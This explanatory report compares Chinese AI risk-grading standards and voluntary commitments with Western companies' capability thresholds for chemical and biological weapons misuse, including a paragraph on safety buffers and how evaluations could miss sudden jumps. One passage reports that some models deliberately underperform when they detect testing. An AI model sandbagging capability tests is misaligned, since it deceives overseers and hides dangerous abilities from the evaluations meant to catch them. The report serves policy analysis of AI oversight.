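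OpenAI went furthest in testing what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, by fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology before release. DeepSeek's tests appear to be less demanding. According to 刘, DeepSeek must test every model it intends to publish without service-level guardrails, although 程 lists this only as a condition for L2. Such tests cover ordinary use of a downloaded model, but neither account mentions testing what someone could do by retraining the model to remove its refusals.

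*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed models, arguing that nobody can contain a model after release and existing safeguards and regulations are inadequate. A developer can instead offer a model through its own service first, then give vetted researchers wider access, and publish the weights only if testing supports it. DeepSeek's separate approvals and staged releases are a step towards this approach. It helps most in biology, where a few months of testing by specialists could reveal abilities that a bank of 2,000 questions about forbidden content would miss.

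## Chinese risk grading and Western capability thresholds

Chinese official documents mostly grade an AI application by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. The large Western developers set capability thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one, regardless of which product uses the model. The two methods can give very different results for a model that knows a great deal about viruses. DeepSeek's release rules also depend on what a model can do.

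### From a computing threshold to five levels

TC260 proposed both risk grading and a capability threshold in 2024. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), published the day Framework 1.0 was released, reported that it included a "tiered and category-based management system" for AI applications. Officials would sort applications by their features, functions and settings, and test them according to their risk. TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity had reached a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safeguards at every stage from design to maintenance.

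The committee gave no figure for the threshold. Regulators elsewhere, including the European Union, use the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of a model's ability, since a developer knows the amount in advance and can hardly dispute it. But it is a poor guide to weapons risk, because a small model trained only on biological data may need little computing power and still be more useful to a weapon maker than a huge general model. Still, with a register of the largest systems, the government would at least have known which companies to ask about dangerous abilities.

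China's existing register is based instead on whether a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. It had more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, and officials added 48 services in March 2026, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). A company that kept a model for its own researchers would have nothing to file under these rules, even if the model were the most capable in the country.

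In Framework 2.0, TC260 turned the general idea of grading into a scheme with three factors. Level of intelligence is how capable and independent a system is. Nature of the application is the system's setting and purpose, so the same model counts as riskier in a hospital than in a video game. Scale is how widely people use the system. SESEC lists five resulting risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

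Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 meant it as a template for each industry's regulators to adapt for their own rules. A financial regulator, for example, could decide what counts as large scale for an AI system that approves loans. This approach is sensible for finance or medicine, where a regulator already knows the industry. It is less suited to weapons misuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a homework assistant or a coding tool, and no industry regulator is responsible for every product that might answer.

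Framework 3.0 keeps the three factors. TC260's second principle in the framework is to grade risks by application setting, level of intelligence, scale and similar dimensions, and to match countermeasures to the grade. The Chinese wording leaves the list open, so a regulator could add a test of weapons-related ability without contradicting the framework. China National Radio reported that the new version emphasizes grading and matching measures to the grade more than its predecessors did.

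The details are in an appendix on grading principles, which takes up three pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for the next appendix, on managing the risks of agents. Three pages are enough to explain the factors and levels, but hardly enough to specify tests and safeguards for every kind of risk at every level. TC260 has left most of that work to a separate national standard.

### The July 2026 draft

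TC260 published a draft of that standard on 15 July 2026. The standard will be voluntary, and companies that develop or operate AI applications would use it to grade their own products.

The company first classifies the application by its setting, its task, and its capability and autonomy. The setting might be finance, healthcare, education or public services, and the task might be generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. This list omits scale, one of the three factors in the frameworks, although a company could still consider it when estimating how much harm a failure would do.

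The company uses the classification to identify which risks apply. According to China Briefing, an appendix to the draft lists risks to cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics, along with the "derivative" effects on society that Framework 2.0 introduced. Help with a biological weapon would fit most naturally under the physical world. To set the grade, the company considers how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. They look like another translation of the levels in Framework 2.0, and the top four names match the scale that Chinese emergency law uses for accidents and disasters.

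The strictest applicable result sets the overall level, so an application with four low risks and one major risk counts as major. This matters for weapons misuse because an average would hide one catastrophic risk among dozens of trivial ones.

Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. An engineered epidemic would be extremely severe, but nobody has good figures for how likely a given chatbot is to contribute to one. Companies can estimate the likelihood of common failures, such as wrong medical advice, from their own records, but they have no records of an attack that has never happened. A company that considers its chatbot very unlikely to contribute to an epidemic could therefore justify a low or general grade, while a more cautious company with an identical product could grade the same risk as major.

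The grade also has few consequences so far. China Briefing's account of the draft mentions no level at which a company must add a safeguard or keep a product off the market. Those duties would have to come from other standards or from industry regulators. In July 2026, TC260 invited participants to help write security documents for AI in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Healthcare is the closest of the three to biology, but a document for hospitals would probably be about patients rather than pathogens.

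It is also unclear when the standard will be ready. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* and China Briefing both give 13 September 2027 as the end of the public consultation. China Briefing considers the 14-month period unusually long and suggests that TC260 expects many comments from industry. But the year may be a misprint for 2026, because 13 September is exactly 60 days after 15 July, and 60 days is the usual consultation period for a Chinese national standard. If so, the consultation closed the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, and a final standard could come much sooner than the published date implies.

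### What Western companies measure

A capability threshold describes something a model could help a person do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets a "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. A model without those abilities counts as an acceptable risk, however many people use it.

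Since thorough testing takes time, Google relies on early warning tests with an alert threshold set below the critical level. This safety buffer is meant to ensure that a model does not pass the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. It tests the model with additional tools and software, because outsiders may get more capability from a model than its developer did.

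Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses threat scenarios, which describe how a particular kind of attacker, skilled or unskilled, could cause a catastrophe. Meta usually tests the model without safeguards, and rates the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower according to how much the model would contribute to a scenario. It then adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. Meta commits to comparing the model's results with those of human experts in its published reports, where expert results are available.

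The four companies word their thresholds differently. The table below gives the thresholds that apply to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's come from its Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in February 2026, OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google's from version 3.0 of its framework.

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters that block help with such weapons, and stronger protection of the model's weights against theft |
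| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model significantly helps a threat actor, such as a moderately funded team with experts, to produce new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Much stronger safeguards, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and only partly promises to adopt alone |
| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
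| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human intervention | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google, critical capability level | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable before outside release, and adequate security for the weights |
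| Meta, critical and high | The model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological scenario that could end in catastrophe | Safeguards that Meta has defined, put in place and validated before it deploys the model |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. The lower threshold is close to the concern about non-experts that TC260 raised in 2024, while the higher one is about help for trained people.

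Nuclear weapons get much less attention. Google's threshold covers all CBRN weapons, while Anthropic's and Meta's cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research and gives them no threshold of their own, although the company's separate Frontier Governance Framework includes them. The companies have a reasonable case for giving nuclear weapons less attention, since the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is obtaining the material.

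Crossing a threshold usually leads to a more heavily guarded product, and none of the thresholds automatically ends a project. Google's developers may continue to improve a model that has reached the critical level for misuse. The company needs a safety case, its term for the argument about safeguards, only to release the model externally. It lists measures that could support the safety case, including training the model to refuse, monitoring, closing accounts, verifying users and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

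### Tighter in some places, looser in others

Companies often rewrite these policies, sometimes tightening some parts while loosening others. Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop training or withhold a model if its safeguards were not ready for the model's abilities. In the new version, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought every developer should take, and committed to delaying only under narrower conditions, which depend partly on its competitors. It also promised regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will continue without it. That may be true, but outsiders had valued the old promise because it did not depend on what competitors did.

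OpenAI had already made a similar allowance in April 2025. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under a related provision in Google's framework, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

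Like DeepSeek's comparison with existing models, both provisions let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Google acknowledges that certain safeguards benefit society much less if only some companies adopt them.

Other changes were stricter. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions of its critical levels with version 3.0, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" to the critical ones in some fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, describes the April version as an improvement overall. It highlights the tracked levels and a higher security standard but calls the new governance section thin.

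In the previous version of Meta's framework, a model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. Hardly any model could uniquely enable an attack, since an attacker can nearly always find another source of help. The new wording can apply to a model that makes an attack much easier without being indispensable. Meta also added loss of control to the risks the framework covers, and now plans to publish a report on every advanced model it releases, whether open or closed.

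### Anthropic's judgements on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic first used its stricter protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. In a trial, people with that model wrote far better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The result did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but Anthropic added them because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI reasoned in the same way two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution.

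By September 2026 this was routine. "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" treats that model as reaching Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons. The decision did not prevent the model's release, but it required the protections that go with the threshold, much as a laboratory handles an uncertain sample under the rules for the more dangerous possibility.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. This is much harder to establish, because a company can give students a planning task and compare their scores, but it cannot ask experts to build a new pathogen to see whether the model helps. It has to rely on substitutes, such as harmless research problems, specialists' opinions and tests of whether the model can produce original ideas in biology. A model could do poorly on all of these and still help with one dangerous project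 that nobody thought to test.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 in his post "Fable and Mythos 5.2", but he doubted that tests of this sort would catch a step change in advance. His doubt applies to the whole method, because a safety buffer works only if abilities improve gradually. Suppose a company sets its alert level at 70 on some scale and its danger level at 90, and each new model gains about 10 points. The company then gets a warning one or two models ahead. If one model jumps from 65 to 95, the company learns of the danger only when it has a dangerous model.

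A late discovery would still be useful if it came before release, since the company could withhold the model until it had better safeguards. But the weights would already exist, employees might already be using them, and someone could steal them. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. That helps if progress speeds up gradually, but not if capabilities jump without warning.

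Deliberate underperformance is another difficulty. In a box on unexpected behaviour in Framework 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports that some models strategically lower their performance when they detect that they are being tested. The effect is much worse for capability tests than for content tests, because a model that deliberately fails a biology exam looks safer than it is, while a model that behaves well under observation at least shows that it has learned the rules.

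### One model under both systems

A hypothetical company has a new model that solves practical laboratory problems better than most virologists. In a trial, it also helps students write much better plans for work with a dangerous virus. The company wants to offer the model as a public chatbot with 80 million users, a research assistant for 200 scientists at a vaccine firm, and a free download.

Under the Chinese draft, the company would grade the chatbot and the research assistant separately. The chatbot is highly capable, generates content in a general setting, and could mislead or upset a great many people. It might well be graded relatively serious or major as a result, mostly because of what it might say about politics, health or other people. Weapons misuse could raise the grade if the company thought of it and considered it likely enough. The company would also have to file the chatbot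 and test it with the usual question banks before launch.

The research assistant might receive a lower grade because it has a few hundred trained users and supports decisions that people make themselves. If the company connected it to laboratory equipment, the task would become autonomous control, and the grade would probably rise because of the danger of accidents. Without that connection, the company could reasonably call the risk low or general. Yet the research assistant gives the most detailed answers about viruses of any of the company's products, and a dishonest employee would learn more from it than from the chatbot.

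The free download is the hardest to grade. The draft is for developers and operators of applications, and a set of weights has no setting or task until someone builds a product with it. The company might therefore have nothing to grade. Each business that used the model would grade its own product, but someone who ran it at home to plan an attack would not grade anything.

A Western company would start by testing the model once, without safeguards. These results would probably put the model over Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and OpenAI's High threshold, and quite possibly over Google's and Meta's, depending on how each company interpreted the trial. The finding would apply to all three plans, because the model has the same abilities in each.

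The company could still release the chatbot with filters for biological questions, account monitoring and better protection for the weights. It could relax some filters for the research assistant after checking the vaccine firm and its staff, since legitimate virologists need answers that the public does not. Google explicitly lets its staff consider the size of a release, and notes that small private deployments may pose much less risk than public ones. Western companies therefore also consider how a model will be used, but only after they have established what it can do.

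Offering the model for download would be in serious doubt, because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. It would still be possible under Google's criteria, which allow the company to accept weaker security for the weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Meta considers open release as one of several forms of deployment, and would update its published assessment if a closed model later became open.

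The two systems would differ again when the company improved the model. If the model's knowledge of virology doubled but the chatbot kept the same users and purpose, only one of the three factors in TC260's frameworks, the level of intelligence, might change. A general measure of intelligence could easily miss progress in one science. Google's policy, by contrast, calls for another risk assessment whenever a model has meaningful new capabilities.

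The Chinese method does better, however, if a hospital uses a mediocre model to decide which patients to treat first. The model has no useful information about weapons and would fall far below all the Western thresholds. A Chinese company would have good reason to give it a high grade, because the hospital relies on its decisions and mistakes could kill people. Western companies' safety policies are not designed to catch this danger, although Western governments have other rules for medical software.

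### What grading by use can miss

TC260's method works best when harm comes from a product's intended use, because the setting then shows who could be hurt and how badly. But a person who wants to build a weapon ignores the intended use. To that person, a tutoring app and a research tool are both ways to reach a model, and the more useful one is whichever provides more information and refuses fewer requests.

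Scale is also less informative for weapons than for other harms. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, ten times as many users means roughly ten times as much damage, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack. Scale still affects the odds. If one user in 50 million wanted to attempt such an attack, a service with 100 million users would have about two of them, whereas a service with 500 users would have a one-in-100,000 chance of having any. This calculation assumes that attackers are spread evenly among services, but they would look for the service that helped them most, however small.

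Officials could fix much of this within the existing scheme. The draft already includes the application's capability, and TC260 could define it to cover the results of chemical and biological tests on the underlying model. Because the strictest result decides the grade, a bad result in biology would raise the grade of every product built on that model. The companies would need a common set of tests and someone to check the results, and the standard would still have to state what a high grade requires. Grading hospitals, banks and schools by use works well and could continue.

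### Companies as their own judges

The main weakness of the Western thresholds is that the company controls every step. It writes the threshold, designs the tests, interprets the results and can change the policy afterwards. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either can approve the release, although the board has oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly objects that Google relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

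The wording leaves much room for that judgement. "Significantly", "substantially" and "meaningful" are hardly more exact than TC260's "greatly", and none of the four companies attaches a number to them in the threshold itself. People could reasonably disagree about whether the better plans in Anthropic's trial show significant help with a weapon or only with a document. Google concedes that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". A company that has spent heavily on a model also has an incentive to decide close cases in favour of release.

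It is hard even to tell what the policies commit companies to. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, to assess the policies that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Stelling and colleagues also note that new laws increasingly treat the policies as a means of holding companies to account, so vague wording matters more than it did when the policies were purely voluntary.

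Companies have so far behaved better than their incentives would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI added costly safeguards before they had proof that their models had crossed a threshold, and Meta adopted a definition of critical risk that its models are more likely to meet. But these decisions concerned the lower thresholds, where the response is a filter that few customers notice. Nobody yet knows what a company would do if a finding at the higher threshold meant holding back its best model while a competitor released an equal one, and Anthropic's 2026 revision makes it less certain that the company would withhold the model.

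China's method also has the problem of self-assessment. Under the July draft, developers and operators grade themselves, and they have their own reasons to prefer a low grade. The difference is that Chinese officials can already test a public chatbot before launch. An inspector could question a company's grade, but the present standards set no agreed level of biological ability to check it against.

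## The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, three months after TC260 released Framework 1.0, the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The commitments are voluntary, and 17 companies were the first to sign them. None of the six articles mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or people who deliberately misuse a model.

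### The six articles

In the first article, companies promise to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and to set up specialised teams that assess risks from development to deployment. They also promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". Each company chooses its own baselines and does not have to publish them. A baseline could be a threshold for weapons, such as a decision not to release a model that gives beginners serious help with a dangerous virus, or it could be a limit on abusive language.

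In the same article, the signatories promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". This may be the most important promise for weapons misuse, since several of them let anyone download their models. The AIIA did not specify which measures are appropriate, so a company could claim to have kept the promise whether it put a warning in the licence or had biologists test the model for months.

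In the second article, companies promise to "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", using red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A red team could include questions about pathogens under healthcare, but a company could also keep the promise by checking only whether its model gives sound medical advice.

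In the third article, on data, companies promise to look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and stop their models from revealing business secrets or private information. They do not promise to leave weapons knowledge out of the training data, a step TC260 had recommended that September.

In the fourth article, companies promise to monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, carry out penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and prepare for emergencies. These measures could indirectly help prevent weapons misuse by making a closed model's weights harder to steal, but they make no difference for a model whose weights the company publishes.

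In the fifth article, on transparency, companies promise to disclose how they manage safety and to explain their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They also promise to tell the public about potential risks, for example in model documentation or service agreements. They do not promise to publish their safety test results.

In the last article, companies promise to study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings. "Uncontrollable elements" is the closest the 2024 text comes to mentioning a catastrophic risk, but it refers to systems that behave in unintended ways, not to people who misuse them.

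The AIIA may have left out the weapons warning in Framework 1.0, which was already public, because the signatories make very different products. Virology has little to do with a facial-recognition company's work, and a general text was easier for all 17 to sign. Another possible reason is that the industry ministry, which guides the AIIA, has to consider growth as well as safety.

### Who signed, and who did not

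The first 17 signatories were:

- the internet and cloud companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- the model developers 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- the older AI companies Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and the security company 360

An English reader could easily miss some of the signatories because the translation in the AGORA database renders DeepSeek's legal name as "DeepQuest" and lists MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Someone who searched the page for "DeepSeek" would wrongly conclude that the company had not signed.

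Five more companies had joined by July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names them as Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecommunications equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin are security companies, so the additions included few developers of leading models. The total was still 22 in January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance.

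The most important leading Chinese developers missing from the 22 companies named by July 2025 are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun. Their absence is not a reliable sign of indifference to safety. Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more concrete step than anything the Commitments require. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for externally verifiable red lines on AI behaviour.

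### What companies promised at Seoul

The Chinese text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in May 2024 at an AI summit held by Britain and South Korea. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Zhipu was the only signatory from China. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

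Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the AIIA's text, since the two contain similar promises and some identical wording. As a precedent, he notes that China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. He thinks the government often prepares to accept an international idea by first giving it a Chinese origin.

The table compares the main promises.

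| Promise | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | Yes, before release or update | Yes, to look for severe threats |
| Explain what models can do and where they fall short | Yes | Yes |
| Set up internal structures for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Secure training data and infrastructure | Yes, with an article on each | Yes, in less detail |
| Take safety measures for open-source releases | Yes, in general terms | No specific line |
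| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No, only self-chosen "baselines" | Yes |
| Refrain from developing or deploying a model whose risks are too great | No | Yes, in extreme cases |

Under the Seoul commitments, a company sets thresholds in advance for intolerable risks, explains publicly how it will measure those risks, and plans what to do if a model crosses a threshold. If the company cannot reduce the risk enough, it must not develop or deploy the model. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary at the time, emphasised that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also accepted these commitments, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

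Suppose a company finds that its new model gives students substantial help with a dangerous virus. If the company signed the Seoul commitments, it should already have a published threshold to compare the result with and a plan for what to do next. If it signed only the Chinese commitments, it should have a safety team and have tested the model before release, but it could still release the model with a sentence about risks in the service agreement without breaking any of those commitments.

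The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so they do not guarantee that a company will address weapons. In practice, the largest Western developers have all set a threshold for biological weapons. A Chinese signatory could do the same as part of a "baseline", but nothing in the AIIA's text would lead it to.

Singer suggests that the AIIA omitted red lines for economic reasons. The government wanted AI to support growth and did not want to appear to overregulate it after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 years. Red lines would also have been awkward for the signatories that publish their model weights and cannot recall them.

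Even so, the Commitments could matter more than most voluntary texts. In May 2019, the AIIA published a draft pledge on self-discipline, which New America's *Translation* (2019) describes as relatively general. Singer writes that the alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the Commitments also become the basis for rules, officials will have to take thresholds and provisions on weapons from another source, such as TC260's frameworks, because the Commitments contain neither.

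### The disclosures of July 2025

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting information on how companies were carrying out the Commitments. By July, 18 companies had disclosed what they were doing, and CAICT and the AIIA published 43 examples on a new website. The examples cover topics such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

The disclosures were a step forward, since the companies had signed the commitments only seven months earlier and no law required them to disclose anything. But Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic" and learned little from them about individual companies. For weapons misuse, a useful disclosure would state which dangerous abilities a company tests for, which results it would consider concerning and how it would respond. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether a "baseline" covers biology at all.

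CAICT's January 2026 research report gives a better idea of what Chinese companies choose to describe. Its examples include a Tencent tool that scans 30 kinds of AI components for security flaws, code audits at iFlytek, and a guide to AI risks at China Mobile. These are sensible security measures, but none tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

In the report, CAICT advises developers to set separate limits for ordinary compliance and for frontier risks. For ordinary compliance, it cites Alibaba's requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAICT would probably have cited one of the 18 companies instead if any had disclosed a comparable policy.

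Elsewhere in the report, CAICT lists the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons among events whose probability is difficult to calculate. It also says developers have trouble turning abstract principles into practical requirements. Both points are fair, but a company can test what its model can do without knowing how likely an attack is.

CAICT has not yet independently checked the companies' disclosures, so the 43 examples are still self-reported. It proposes that the industry use testing to verify that the disclosures are true and the measures work.

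### A second round or a work plan?

On 26 July 2025, CAICT presented a revised version of the commitments, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is the network that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. The framework's first five articles are almost the same as in 2024. A new seventh article covers international cooperation, public education and skills.

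The sixth article now covers misuse. Companies would study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". This is the closest either version comes to mentioning weapons. "High-risk scenarios" could easily include an attempt to make a biological weapon, but the term is undefined, and a company could apply it to financial fraud or attacks on power stations instead. The later version also removes the references to agents and robots.

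At the same session, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is secretary-general of the AIIA, warned that advanced AI could be misused for CBRN weapons. The people responsible for the text clearly knew about the danger, and Yu's speech is a good guide to what they meant by "high-risk". However, the speech does not bind companies that follow the text.

Commentators disagree about what this document was. AI Frontiers called it a "second round of commitments" and described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent. On this view, DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, had signed in 2024 and then declined to renew its promises. A reader commenting below the article called it "highly misleading" and said the document was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises.

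The July text contains no tasks, deadlines or division of labour, so "work plan" describes it poorly. It has the same form as the 2024 version and is presented as a "code of conduct". Companies have probably not signed it. CAICT's notice lists institutions that presented the text, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but lists no company as a signatory. In January 2026, CAICT gave a total of 22 signatures for the 2024 Commitments and none for the July text.

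The companies therefore do not seem to have been asked to sign in July, so DeepSeek would have had no chance to decline. AI Frontiers may have relied on a list that CAICT did not publish, but without such a list, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to safety. If there was no July signing, the clause on abuse in high-risk scenarios also has weaker support than the rest, because the 22 companies signed a version without it, although CAICT said it would work with the signatories to carry out the new text.

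### Later promises and tests

The AIIA has since led a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. It has also written industry standards for agents.

CAICT announced a new series of safety evaluations for 2026 and is using the AIIA to persuade companies to take part. These evaluations could supply the independent checks that the Commitments lack. Naming the companies in published results will matter as much as the testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT anonymised most of the results it had reported before. Anonymous results may help a company fix its model, but customers and other governments cannot use them to judge whether that company has kept its commitments.

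Some companies have also changed their practices. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department and that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. ByteDance's new department fits the promise to set up safety teams, and Zhipu's staged rollout could be a safety measure for an open-source release. Neither is evidence that the company set a limit for biological or chemical weapons.

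### Who has published a safety policy

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. In November 2025, it looked for published safety frameworks from eight developers and found one from each of the five American companies but none from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud. The resulting *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed the three Chinese companies, along with Meta and xAI, well behind the leaders, but noted promising signs in some of the trailing companies.

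The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, again found no published framework from any of the three Chinese companies. Zhipu's overall grade fell from D to D-minus and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba Cloud's stayed at D-minus. Companies without a framework received some credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

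Zhipu has the weakest excuse for not publishing a framework, because it promised at Seoul to do so. The signatories were supposed to publish theirs by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Zhipu still had none almost 16 months after that summit. The framework was the part of the Seoul promise that outsiders could check most easily. Zhipu is more open than its Chinese competitors in other ways. It was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, and reviewers credited it with some safety research and preparations for incidents.

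By September 2025, the number of Seoul signatories had grown from 16 to 20. AI Frontiers wrote the following month that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The French company Mistral, which signed at Seoul, also had no framework by June 2026. Its overall score was the lowest in the index, below those of all three Chinese companies.

Western companies have meanwhile retreated from the strictest part of the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. This narrows the practical difference between the Seoul and Chinese commitments, since the promise to hold back a dangerous model is the main Seoul provision missing from the Chinese text. They still differ because the four companies publish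 thresholds, and outsiders can criticise changes to them.

The index is a limited measure of compliance. The institute relies mostly on public information and admits that it has difficulty separating poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. The reviewers' standards are also much closer to the Seoul commitments than to the AIIA's text, and a company could receive an F even if it kept every promise it made in December 2024. The seven reviewers did include Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the panel was not exclusively Western.

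The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

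Seven of the nine developers have signed the Commitments, ByteDance through a subsidiary and the others directly. Almost two years later, there is still very little public evidence that the promised testing takes place, or that it includes biology and chemistry. The figures do not prove that the signatories broke the Commitments, because they promised to test their models and describe the risks, but not to publish the results. The companies may have tested in private, and many of the releases came before December 2024.

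The companies' incentives help to explain this. Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and regulators concentrate on whether AI-generated content follows state rules. Such a company will focus on the tests that officials require for registration, which do not have to include any questions about weapons. Several people also told the Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power left less of it for testing. That may be true of expensive evaluations, but writing and publishing a threshold takes hardly any computing power.

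DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December 2026, which came after the index and the SemiAnalysis count, is the clearest change so far. Its limits on releasing models with chemical or biological risks come closer to the Seoul promise than anything in the AIIA's text, although DeepSeek did not sign at the summit. But because the policy compares each model with its competitors, it does not set a fixed point at which a model's help with a weapon becomes intolerable. Its strictest rule applies to publishing weights, whereas the Seoul promise also covers developing a model and offering it as a service.

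Other Chinese companies that want fixed limits could draw on a voluntary research framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It proposes red lines and earlier warning levels for biological and chemical risks.

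## What tests show about Chinese models and weapons questions

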